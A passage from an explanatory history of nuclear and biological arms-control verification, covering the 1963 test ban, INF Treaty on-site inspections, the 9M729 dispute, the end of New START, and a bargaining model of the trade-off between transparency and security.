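In another objection to a small quota, Dean told Kuznetsov that two or three inspections a year would in practice mean one, because the United States would never dare to use its last. In the model, a single inspection has a 5 per cent chance of finding one test among 20 tremors.

### A ban with underground tests left out

Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate. Richards and Zavales doubt that a comprehensive ban would have passed even if the two sides had agreed on the number of inspections. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and for the first time did not also insist on a pause in underground tests. Negotiators began work in Moscow on 15 July and had a text ten days later. It did not mention verification, and each side relied on its own national technical means.

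Leaving underground tests out of the treaty removed the need for the inspections the Soviet government disliked. But the treaty did ban tests in outer space, even though a panel under Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, had reported in 1962 that they would be difficult to detect. Perhaps this seemed safe because a government that could legally test underground had little reason to test secretly in space.

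Radioactive fallout dropped sharply, but testing did not. Over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, and seismologists learned a great deal from the recordings. They found that when an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake sends much stronger waves along the surface. In one 1963 study, most earthquakes produced surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from explosions of matching size. By the late 1960s, comparing the two kinds of waves could have provided the monitoring the United States had wanted in 1963. Analysts turned out to be at risk of mistaking about zero Soviet and Chinese earthquakes a year for a 5 kt explosion, compared with Romney's 100 to 500.

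American negotiators had therefore been demanding inspections largely to explain tremors that better analysis would soon have explained. They could not have known this at the time, but they could have allowed for improvement, for example with an inspection quota that shrank as the instruments got better. Dean came close to proposing this when he told Kuznetsov that the number of inspections should be reviewed regularly, based on scientific evidence.

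### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

In the 1970s American officials called their standard "adequate" verification. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, explained during the debate on SALT II that the United States did not have to catch every violation, but it had to notice any large enough to pose a significant risk, and notice it in time to respond.

The Reagan administration considered this too lax and called for "effective" verification. Nitze, by then an arms control adviser to Reagan, defined the term at the Senate's 1988 hearings on the INF Treaty. He said verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant Soviet violation of the limits in time to respond and deny the Soviets the benefit.

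The two definitions are nearly identical, but officials applied them differently. Reagan's officials wanted data exchange and on-site inspection as well as satellites, and they treated small violations as important because a government that cheats in small ways may also cheat in large ones.

Neither standard would have settled the argument over three or seven inspections, because people disagreed about what was militarily significant. A 1958 panel chaired by Bethe concluded that a ban would pose little risk to the United States, because continued testing would help the Soviet Union catch up. Nitze's 1962 panel thought that explosions too small to detect would still let Soviet scientists study most of the important principles of weapon design.

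Both standards also depend on being able to respond. The United States easily detected that the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961. But American weapons laboratories had not been allowed to buy cable during the pause, in case it looked like preparation for a test. They carried out a small underground explosion within two weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. A second panel under Bethe concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the research for the new series during the pause, which no seismograph or inspection of tremors could have revealed. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support for the treaty conditional on keeping the laboratories ready to resume atmospheric testing promptly.

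### A treaty with no checking at all

The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but provided for no inspections and no declarations that anyone could check. It opened for signature in April 1972, a month before SALT I was signed. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its own germ weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they had little military use, so secret Soviet cheating seemed a tolerable risk.

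The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American analysts suspected a leak from the plant, but they had no right to visit it, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992.

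Inspections might not have stopped the Soviet biological weapons programme. The same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and staff can clean the tanks before inspectors arrive. But even imperfect access would have made so large a programme harder to run, and made it harder for the Soviets to keep blaming contaminated meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. It might also have reassured the Soviets about American compliance. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who emigrated in 1992, said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

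### Measuring each other's tests

The test-ban dispute shifted from whether a tremor was an explosion to how large the explosion was. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. The United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990, and during the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit.

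The problem was that an explosion in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out most of its tests, produces a stronger signal abroad than the same explosion in Nevada. Richards and Zavales give later formulas for both sites:

- Nevada: *M* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*
- Kazakhstan: *M* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

A test in Kazakhstan at the legal limit of 150 kt should register a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst using the Nevada formula would read that as about 470 kt, roughly three times the limit. American analysts knew they had to correct for the difference but disagreed about how much. They could not settle this from abroad without knowing the true yield of at least one Soviet explosion.

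In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the two governments let each other measure the yield of a nuclear test. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Americans favoured a cable buried close to the bomb. As the shock wave spreads through the rock, it crushes the cable from one end, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The Soviets preferred seismic measurement, which did not require foreigners beside the shaft.

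The cable let the Americans measure the yield of a Soviet test without relying on seismic waves, so they could check their seismic correction for Kazakhstan. In June 1990 the two sides signed a new protocol that let each measure the other's larger tests on site, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force that December.

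## On-site inspection under the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km and never to build or test another. The ban covered both nuclear and conventional missiles, so inspectors did not have to determine which type of warhead a missile carried. In September 1988, when American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear test in Kazakhstan, other Americans had just spent two months counting missiles at Soviet bases under the treaty.

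### Why satellites were not enough

The Soviet SS-20, the missile that prompted the negotiations, travelled on a 12-wheeled truck that also raised and fired it. It could carry three warheads about 5,000 km. According to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspections, the Soviet Union deployed 654 of these missiles and 509 launchers between 1977 and 1987. Satellites could find the bases and count the garages, but they could not see through a closed roof, and crews could drive the launchers into the surrounding countryside.

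A total ban made the satellites more useful in one respect. Under SALT, analysts had to compare a count of launchers with a ceiling, but after the INF deadline, a single SS-20 anywhere would be a violation. However, analysts had to distinguish the SS-20 from the SS-25, another Soviet mobile missile that looked much like it. The treaty allowed the SS-25 because it was an ICBM.

The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* reports that the SS-20 and SS-25 had similar first stages, came in canisters of about the same size and weight, and left the factory in similar railcars. The SS-25 had three stages rather than two, and its second stage was 3.07 metres long, compared with 2.87 metres for the SS-20's. Inspectors therefore had to detect a 20 cm difference in the length of a rocket stage inside a closed canister. The Soviet Union also assembled both missiles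 at the same plant in Votkinsk, west of the Urals, and intended to keep making SS-25s there.

### How the two sides agreed to inspection

In the Stockholm Document of September 1986, the Soviet government had accepted inspections on its own territory and given up the veto over them that it had demanded in the test-ban talks. Earlier treaties had provided for inspections in Antarctica and outer space, but not inside either superpower. At Stockholm, 35 states agreed to announce any military exercise involving more than 17,000 troops 42 days ahead and to invite the others to observe it. A state could also demand to send a team of four officers to inspect an exercise. Harahan counts only five such inspections in 1987, one of them American, and they covered troops and tanks, not nuclear missiles.

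In December 1979 NATO decided to answer the Soviet SS-20 missile by putting 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe, while offering to negotiate. In November 1981 Reagan proposed that neither side have any such missiles. The Soviet Union would have had to scrap missiles already in service in exchange for the United States cancelling a deployment that had not yet begun. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in November 1983, as the first American missiles reached Europe.

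Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and, for reasons historians still dispute, reversed most of the Soviet position over the next two years. The Federation of American Scientists dates Soviet acceptance in principle of intrusive inspection to the Reykjavik summit of October 1986. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making a treaty conditional on limits to American missile defence. By July he had accepted a worldwide ban, and his negotiators had agreed in principle to exchange data, let Americans watch missiles being destroyed, and open bases to inspection.

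The United States then had to decide how much inspection it wanted. In the spring of 1987 American negotiators had asked for the right to inspect any suspicious site at any time. The demand carried little risk while they expected Moscow to refuse. But Soviet negotiators began to accept it, and to insist that the same right apply to American and allied territory. American intelligence agencies, defence contractors and some allied governments then had to consider which of their own buildings Soviet officers might ask to see.

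In August 1987 the United States dropped its demand for "anytime, anywhere" inspection. Officials explained that a worldwide ban was easier to check than the earlier plan, which would have let each side keep missiles with 100 warheads. They were right, because a state with no legal missiles has no missile bases, crews or exercises that could hide illegal ones. But the United States was clearly also worried about giving Soviet inspectors the same access. Harahan notes that the Joint Chiefs of Staff worried about Soviet inspectors on American bases even under the narrower rules. Officials still considered wider inspection for later agreements. At the Senate hearings in 1988 Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, said the next treaty, on long-range weapons, might well include some form of "anytime, anywhere" inspection.

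### Data exchange and baseline inspections

Each side first declared what it had. A memorandum attached to the treaty listed the number of missiles, launchers and pieces of support equipment at each site, with photographs and technical data. The Soviet Union declared 130 sites, some of them in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The United States declared 31, at home and in five allied countries. The two governments updated the lists every six months and reported each round of destruction within 48 hours. They sent these messages over a satellite link between two new offices, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in Washington and Moscow.

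The declarations made cheating riskier, because a satellite picture of a missile at an undeclared site would contradict a signed statement. The Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Upbeat After 1st Year* (1989) reports that each side alleged about half a dozen minor violations in the first year. Most involved a stray training missile or launcher that its owner had apparently lost track of until it appeared in satellite pictures.

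Inspectors checked the lists in July and August 1988, in what the treaty called baseline inspections. Richter describes the procedure in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. The inspecting government gave at least 16 hours' notice that a team of up to ten would land at, for example, Moscow, without naming the site to be inspected. The team leader named the site between four and 24 hours after landing. The hosts then had one hour to stop missiles and launchers from leaving it and nine hours to get the team there.

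The team normally had 24 hours at the site. After a briefing, the inspectors could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item. They carried tape measures, scales and radiation detectors. They also brought instant cameras, but only their escorts could take the pictures, and each side received a print. At the end the inspectors wrote a report on what they had seen and measured. Neither they nor their escorts could say whether the host was complying, which was for the two governments to judge.

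The two governments worked out many of the finer rules only after inspections had begun, and eventually wrote them into the December 1989 *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. It allowed a measurement to differ from the declared figure by up to 3 per cent. For the length of an SS-20's second stage, that is about 9 cm, less than half the difference in length between it and the SS-25's second stage.

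The memorandum also shows how wary each side was of the other's instruments. To get its radiation detectors approved, the visiting side had to bring three, let the host buy one to study, and wait 30 days for an answer. The host could ban any device that turned out to do more than the treaty required. The detectors were meant to distinguish SS-20 from SS-25 missiles inside closed canisters, because the SS-20's three warheads give off neutrons in a different pattern from the SS-25's single warhead.

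### Destruction, close-out and short-notice visits

The Soviet Union destroyed its missiles at eight sites and the United States at four, with up to 20 foreign inspectors watching. Crews blew up or burned ballistic missiles and cut cruise missiles in half lengthways. In the first six months, each side could also get rid of up to 100 missiles by launching them. Only the Soviet Union did, launching 72.

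The negotiators set common ceilings for each stage rather than requiring equal reductions, because the Soviet Union had about a thousand more missiles to destroy. After 29 months, for example, neither side's deployed intermediate-range missiles could carry more than 180 warheads in total. The United States could have met this limit with 180 single-warhead missiles, and the Soviet Union with 60 three-warhead SS-20s.

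The treaty did not require anyone to destroy a nuclear explosive. Before destroying a missile, its owner removed and kept the nuclear device and guidance equipment. If each of the 654 SS-20s had its full set of three warheads, the Soviet Union could have kept 1,962 nuclear devices from that type alone. As under SALT, the negotiators limited the large objects that could be checked. But this time they also removed the means of delivering the warheads, so a stored device was of little use until someone fitted it to another weapon.

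Once a base no longer had missiles, inspectors could conduct a close-out inspection within 60 days to confirm that it had closed. Crews that demolished a missile shelter had to leave the remains visible to satellites for six months, unless inspectors came sooner.

Short-notice inspections guarded against a base going back into use. Each side could make 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. If American inspectors had picked at random from 130 Soviet sites, a given site would have had a 15 per cent chance of a visit in each of the first three years. Over the full 13 years its chance of escaping altogether would have been about 22 per cent:

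(110/130)³ × (115/130)⁵ × (120/130)⁵ ≈ 0.22

A government that hid missiles at one of its old bases would therefore have taken a large risk. Hiding them at a site that had never been on the list would have been safer, because inspectors had no right to go there. These visits also excluded missile factories.

### Living outside a missile factory

To check on new production, the two sides used portal monitoring, which means continuously watching everything large enough to matter that leaves a factory. On 2 July 1988, 24 Americans arrived at Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people, to watch the missile plant day and night. The same day, 22 Soviet inspectors began work at Magna, Utah, outside a plant that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant for up to 13 years. The inspectors could patrol the perimeter but could not go inside.

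The American delegation had pressed for portal monitoring, according to the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, and the United States had more use for it than the Soviet Union did. The United States offered Magna for reciprocity, but the Soviet team there had little prospect of finding a violation because the United States had no permitted missile that resembled a banned one.

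The Americans at Votkinsk used more sophisticated equipment than the Soviets at Magna. The Los Angeles Times reported 28 television cameras at Votkinsk and four at Magna. The Americans measured passing vehicles with an infrared scanner and a computer to determine whether anything banned could fit inside. The Soviets used a long pole with black and white stripes for the same purpose. At Magna they could inspect any vehicle carrying a missile stage, or any cargo that the plant declared to be more than 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across.

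At Votkinsk, most of the missiles arrived at the gate in sealed canisters inside railcars. The Americans could weigh and measure the railcars and canisters, but this would not reliably distinguish an SS-25 from an SS-20. Eight times a year, they could choose a canister and have the Soviets open its end so they could look inside. If the plant had sent out a hypothetical 40 missiles in a year, the Americans would have had a one-in-five chance of opening the canister that held a single smuggled SS-20. With two smuggled missiles, the chance of catching at least one would have been about 36 per cent.

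The inspectors lived on about 2.5 acres (one hectare) and had to ask 24 hours in advance to leave. Phyllis Sanders, an American nurse who arrived in 1991, recalled in a letter reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists that the hosts refused about half of these requests. As well as nursing, she worked 12-hour shifts watching the gate, as everybody did.

### The CargoScan dispute

The treaty also let the Americans X-ray each missile as it left. Their machine, CargoScan, worked at 9 million electron volts, about a hundred times the energy of a hospital X-ray. After the plant's locomotive brought out a railcar, the crew pulled it by cable past the X-ray beam. The rays passed through the railcar, the canister and part of the missile. Inspectors could measure the stage inside from the picture and see whether it was too short for an SS-25.

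With enough power and a wide enough view, the machine might also have shown how the Soviets built their rocket motors, or even what was in the fuel. The two sides therefore restricted it to a slice of the missile, and Soviet officials demanded extensive test results to confirm that it showed no more than that. American officials privately thought these requests reasonable. No such machine had existed when the treaty was signed, and building one took longer than expected, so it was not in place until early 1990.

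In late February 1990, Soviet officials raised new objections about how the Americans would store the magnetic tapes, who would follow what procedures, and whether the X-rays were safe. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered that the memorandum signed in December already authorised CargoScan. On 1 March, a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and Peterson asked to scan it. The Soviets would not agree that the machine was ready. Both sides put the railcar in a building inside the American compound, where inspectors watched it for more than a week.

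On the evening of 9 March, plant officials said they were taking the railcar away. Peterson declared that the Soviets were denying the United States its rights, had the railcar photographed, and asked for the canister to be opened. The Soviets opened it, but sent out two more missiles without letting the Americans X-ray them. Secretary of State James Baker protested in a letter to Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reported that the letter was believed to be the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty.

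Delegations from Moscow and Washington then spent five days at the plant and agreed on some technical changes, and CargoScan was working by the end of March. Lifflander (2015) calls the episode a rare low point. The Soviets had broken an agreed procedure, but probably not to hide SS-20s, since they let the Americans look inside the first canister. Their worry that the machine would reveal too much was consistent with everything they had said about it since 1988. Both governments also wanted the treaty they were negotiating on long-range weapons, which helped settle the dispute quickly.

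CargoScan may have been more than the problem required. Even in 1989, it was unclear why the Soviet Union would want to hide a shorter-range SS-20 in the shell of a longer-range SS-25, which it could legally build. The SS-25 could reach the same European cities, and although the SS-20 carried three warheads instead of one, hiding it would have put the whole treaty at risk.

### Opening the roofs for satellites

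Monitoring the factory could not rule out an SS-20 already parked in an SS-25 shelter. The negotiators therefore agreed that the United States could pick an SS-25 base and ask the Soviets to open it to satellite view. Within six hours, crews had to slide back the shelter roofs and drive the missiles on their launchers into the open.

A satellite could then photograph the whole base at once. The launch trucks were easier to tell apart than the missiles, because the SS-20's had six axles and the SS-25's had seven. The United States made six such requests in the treaty's first year, the maximum allowed. Each time, according to the Los Angeles Times, the missiles stayed in view for 12 hours. The rule applied only to the Soviet Union, since the United States had no comparable missile.

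This gave the Americans much of the benefit of an inspection without any foreigner entering the base. The Soviets had to show every launcher at the base within hours, which left little time to swap one missile for another. But they knew when the satellite would be taking pictures and could keep everything else under cover.

### What the inspectors saw destroyed

Both countries finished destroying the missiles banned by the treaty on time. The Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-20 and the United States its last Pershing II in May 1991. The table gives the totals from the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994).

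| Soviet missiles | Destroyed | American missiles | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-20 | 654 | Pershing II | 234 |
| SS-4 | 149 | Pershing IA | 169 |
| SS-5 | 6 | Ground-launched cruise missile | 443 |
| SS-12 | 718 | | |
| SS-23 | 239 | | |
| SSC-X-4 cruise missile | 80 | | |
| **Total** | **1,846** | **Total** | **846** |

Together that makes 2,692 missiles. The agency also counted the inspections up to June 1994:

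| Type | Period | By the United States | By the Soviet Union and its successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | July to August 1988 | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | July 1988 to May 1991 | 137 | 109 |
| Close-out | 1988 to August 1991 | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | From late August 1988 | 105 | 105 |
| Continuous monitoring | From July 1988 | 290 | 279 |

Excluding continuous monitoring, the Americans made 459 visits and the other side 275, mainly because there were many more Soviet sites. Each side used all 105 of the short-notice visits it was allowed, 20 a year for three years and then 15 a year for three more. By the end of that period the missiles had been gone for three years, so neither government seems to have regarded the visits as a formality. The inspections also continued after the break-up of the Soviet Union. Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took over as hosts, and American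 teams gained new points of entry at Minsk, Almaty and Kiev.

### SS-23s in East Germany

The first serious gap emerged in March 1990, with the news that East Germany had 24 Soviet-made SS-23s, a type of missile the Soviet Union had just finished destroying under the treaty. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also had some. Moscow told Washington that it had handed over the East German missiles before the treaty took effect. They no longer belonged to the Soviet Union, so it had not had to declare them, and East Germany had not signed the treaty.

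American officials were dissatisfied with this answer. If the transfer had come later, it would have been a violation. But the explanation relied on a principle the United States itself had insisted on. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union had wanted West Germany's Pershing IA missiles included, and the Americans had refused to let the treaty cover any third country's weapons. Chancellor Helmut Kohl broke the deadlock by promising to scrap the German missiles separately. Richter points out that the INF inspectors did not verify the destruction of allied missiles on either side.

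Soviet negotiators had nevertheless kept quiet about weapons the Americans would obviously have wanted to know about. Inspections could not have exposed these weapons, because they were at East German army bases, which were not on the inspection list. Their existence became public after the Berlin Wall opened and East German politics changed.

### How many SS-20s were there?

Before the treaty, American intelligence agencies disagreed about the size of the SS-20 force, and some estimates were several hundred missiles higher than the number the Soviet Union declared. Opponents of ratification, including Senator Jesse Helms, argued that the Soviet Union might be hiding that many missiles in its countryside.

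Much of the disagreement was about spare missiles. As under SALT, satellites could count launchers fairly well but not missiles in storage. The Soviet Union had 654 missiles for 509 launchers. An analyst who assumed that every launcher had one reload would have expected 1,018 missiles and concluded that 364 were missing. A photograph of a launcher could not show whether the declaration was false or the assumption was wrong.

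The inspections could not settle this either. Baseline inspectors confirmed that the declared missiles were where the Soviet Union said they were, but they could not search undeclared places. The Americans at Votkinsk could not know how many missiles had left the plant before July 1988.

A hidden stock of SS-20s, though, would have had doubtful value. Soviet crews could not have test-fired the missiles or openly exercised with them, so each year they would have had less reason to trust that the missiles would work in a war. The Soviet Union could also aim SS-25s at the same targets. No secret SS-20 force has come to light since the Soviet Union broke up and its declared missile sites passed to six countries. Inspectors could not prove the declaration complete, as the treaty's critics said, but a secret force probably never existed.

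### The 9M729

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001, although the ban had no end date. Vladimir Putin said in February 2007 that the treaty no longer served Russia's interests, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. The United States later concluded that by then Russia was already developing a missile that violated the treaty.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, American officials noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008, raised it with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in July 2014. They did not name the weapon, a ground-launched cruise missile called the 9M729, until late 2017. Press reports said Russia had begun deploying it in December 2016.

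Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, explained in November 2018 how Russia had concealed the purpose of its 9M729 missile. The treaty allowed a state to test a sea- or air-launched cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land. Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 km, as if it were meant for a ship or an aircraft. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a range the treaty prohibited.

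Russia at first denied having any such missile. After the Americans published its name, Russian officials acknowledged the 9M729 but said it was an improved version of a permitted short-range missile. They also said that in its longest test, in September 2017, it had flown less than 480 km. In December 2018 they refused to let the United States inspect it, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018).

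Russia also made accusations against the United States, which had installed Mk-41 launchers at a missile-defence site in Romania. American ships use the same kind of launcher to fire cruise missiles, so Russia said the site could become an illegal missile base. It also complained about American armed drones and target missiles. In January 2019, Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not fly to a forbidden range if the United States showed that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and said Russia had to destroy the 9M729 and its launchers.

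Russia went ahead with a display of the missile's canister on 23 January. Officers said the 9M729 was longer than an older, permitted missile because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system, not more fuel. No American or NATO officials attended. They reasonably objected that seeing a canister doesn't show how far a missile flies. The SALT II negotiators had relied on test flights to classify cruise missiles for the same reason.

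The American case is stronger, partly because Russia denied the missile's existence until the United States named it. The American complaint was also about a missile that had flown, while the Russian complaint about Romania was about what someone might one day put in a launcher. But the United States never published the flight data, so outsiders have had to take the central fact on trust.

The old inspection rights would probably not have uncovered the 9M729, even if they had still been in force when Russia began developing it, which American officials say was in the mid-2000s. They covered sites that had handled the missiles of the 1980s and the gate of a plant that assembled ballistic missiles. Inspectors would have missed a cruise missile made at another factory and tested at a test range where cruise missile tests were legal. American intelligence found it without inspectors. The treaty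 had no way to get inspectors to a new suspicious site, as Washington had given up that demand in August 1987.

The treaty's Special Verification Commission, the joint body for complaints, met about the 9M729 missile in 2016 and 2017 but did not resolve the dispute. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended six months later.

### START I, New START and the end of inspections

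Meanwhile, START I, signed in July 1991, extended the INF Treaty's data exchange, short-notice visits and portal monitoring to long-range weapons. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under its rules until it expired in December 2009. Because START I limited warheads instead of banning a whole class of missile, inspectors had to count warheads. They chose a silo or submarine, the host's crew removed a missile's nose cone and covered the warheads, and the inspectors counted the covered shapes.

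New START, in force from February 2011, dropped the permanent monitors but allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year. Both countries halted the visits in March 2020 because of the Covid pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, complaining that Western sanctions made it hard for its inspectors to travel. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though his government said it would keep to the limits on warheads and launchers.

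In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, but his offer did not include inspections. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor ready. Since then, the two countries have had to monitor each other's long-range missiles with satellites and other national technical means, which the treaty no longer protects from interference.

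## Why being checked can also mean being exposed

An inspector who enters a missile base to look for banned missiles also sees the roads, the guard posts and the permitted missiles nearby. Her government could use this knowledge to attack the base, or to judge how strong the inspected state is. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off, because access that proves a state is keeping a treaty may also reveal weaknesses that its rival can exploit.

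They argue that this trade-off is the main reason arms control is so rare. The usual explanation, that governments fear secret cheating, is incomplete, because a government could remove its rival's fear by letting it look wherever it liked. Something else must be stopping governments from opening up.

### A model of secret arming

Coe and Vaynman's model has a state B that may arm and a state A that watches it. In each period, the two bargain over disputed issues worth 1 in total. A can make B an offer or take a costly action that ends the bargaining, such as an invasion or an arms build-up of its own. If B accepts the offer, it decides whether to invest secretly in arms. If the investment succeeds, A finds out and has to offer B more from then on. If it fails, A may detect the attempt. B can also stay closed, which leaves A with only its own spies and sensors, or open up, which makes detection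 more likely.

Without a deal, B arms, and it stays closed because openness would help A in a fight. B isn't trying to hide its arming, since A already assumes it is happening. A state's refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence that it has something forbidden to hide.

Under a deal, A rewards B for not arming and withdraws the reward if it catches B cheating. A deal without inspectors is possible if and only if:

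*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ −*k* + *δλ*(*N* − *V*)

- *δ*, between 0 and 1, is how much each state values the next period compared with this one.
- *λ* is the chance that one period's investment in arms succeeds, and *k* is its cost.
- *τ* is the chance that A detects an investment that has not succeeded.
- *N* is what B expects over all later periods once it is newly armed, and *V* is what it expects if the deal collapses. The difference is B's gain from arming.
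- *S* is the surplus, or what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war. It equals the total value of the disputed issues over all periods, 1/(1 − *δ*), minus what A and B would each expect without a deal.

The left side is the most A can threaten to take away from B, multiplied by the chance that A detects the cheating and discounted because the punishment comes a period later. The right side is B's temptation to cheat.

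Suppose *δ* is 0.9, so the disputed issues are worth 10 over all periods. Without a deal A expects 6.5 and B expects 2, which leaves a surplus of 1.5. Once newly armed, B would expect 8, a gain of 6. An investment costs 0.1 and has a 10 per cent chance of success. B's temptation is then:

−0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.44

If A has a 10 per cent chance of detecting the investment, the left side is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) × 1.5, or about 0.26, and B would cheat. At 30 per cent, it is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) × 1.5, or about 0.50, and the deal holds. The deal begins to hold at about 25 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

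A satellite that raised the chance of detection from 10 to 30 per cent would therefore make the deal possible, and A would not need B's permission to launch it. B needs closer watching if it can arm quickly, or if a few extra weapons would change the balance of power. By this logic, a limit of zero nuclear weapons is harder to check than a limit of 100, because the first hidden weapon matters more. American officials argued the opposite about missiles in 1987, saying that a total ban was easier to check. Both arguments can be right, because a ban makes cheating more valuable but also means that any missile a satellite sees is a violation.

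### Letting inspectors in

When A's own sensors are not good enough, B can open up. A deal with inspectors has to satisfy the same inequality, using the higher chance of detection that inspections bring. (If A would now punish cheating by fighting, *S* and *V* have to be worked out from what each side would get in that fight.) It also has to satisfy a second condition. Let *W* be what A expects from a conflict that it starts while B is open:

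1 + *δW* − *k* + *δ*[*λN* + (1 − *λ*)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*)

The 1 is the value of the current period. *δW* is what A would get by turning on B in the next period. The rest is what B would get by shutting the inspectors out and arming openly. If these add up to more than the total on the right, no division of the disputed issues gives both states a reason to keep the deal.

With the same invented numbers, the second condition fails once *W* rises above about 7.5. The table compares four kinds of monitoring.

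| Monitoring | Chance of detection | Value of conflict to A | Value of conflict to B | Does the deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spies | 10% | 6.5 | 2 | No, B would cheat |
| Spies and satellites | 30% | 6.5 | 2 | Yes |
| Limited inspections | 50% | 7 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Unlimited inspections | 95% | 8 | 0.8 | No, A could gain too much by attacking |

If inspections revealed only whether B was arming, *W* would stay at 6.5 and some level of inspection would always support a deal, however tempting it was to arm. This would hold even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would be no worse off than without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of arming. In Coe and Vaynman's version, where both states can arm, the surplus has to outweigh both sides' temptations to cheat, and no deal is possible if exposure is too dangerous for either side.

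How much an inspection exposes depends on what else is near the thing being checked. Plants that make nuclear explosive material are large, slow and few. Turning the material into a weapon is a small job that could happen on many military bases and looks like ordinary explosives testing, so checking a ban on it would take inspectors to many more secret sites. Coe and Vaynman think this explains why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Inspectors at those bases could have helped the United States choose targets. They cite Austin Long's 2015 newspaper article, "If You Really Want to Bomb Iran, Take the Deal".

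### Tests outside the Cold War

Between the world wars the great powers limited their large warships, in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, but they never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so the British Admiralty expected to learn of a new one soon, even without inspections. Aircraft factories and conscripts could switch quickly from civilian to military use, so governments thought only inspectors could check limits on them. Inspection was feasible, since Allied officers had done it in Germany after 1919.

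The British government did not want inspectors in Britain. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of "the bareness of the cupboard". He and his colleagues worried that France might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The Americans feared that Japan would learn too much about their defences in the Philippines.

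This is probably Coe and Vaynman's best case. The same governments, in the same years, agreed on the weapons they could watch from outside but not on others, and British officials wrote down their reasons.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed United Nations inspectors, nearly always at Saddam Hussein's palaces or at sites of the security office that guarded him. Inspectors had good reason to visit the office's sites, because it had also been responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. But the United States was helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. In recordings captured after the 2003 invasion, Iraqi officials discuss whether the latest inspection request would endanger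 the regime. Most senior officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had the weapons.

A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether a state was complying would in principle remove the trade-off, but inspections in Iraq showed how hard it is to keep an inspectorate neutral.

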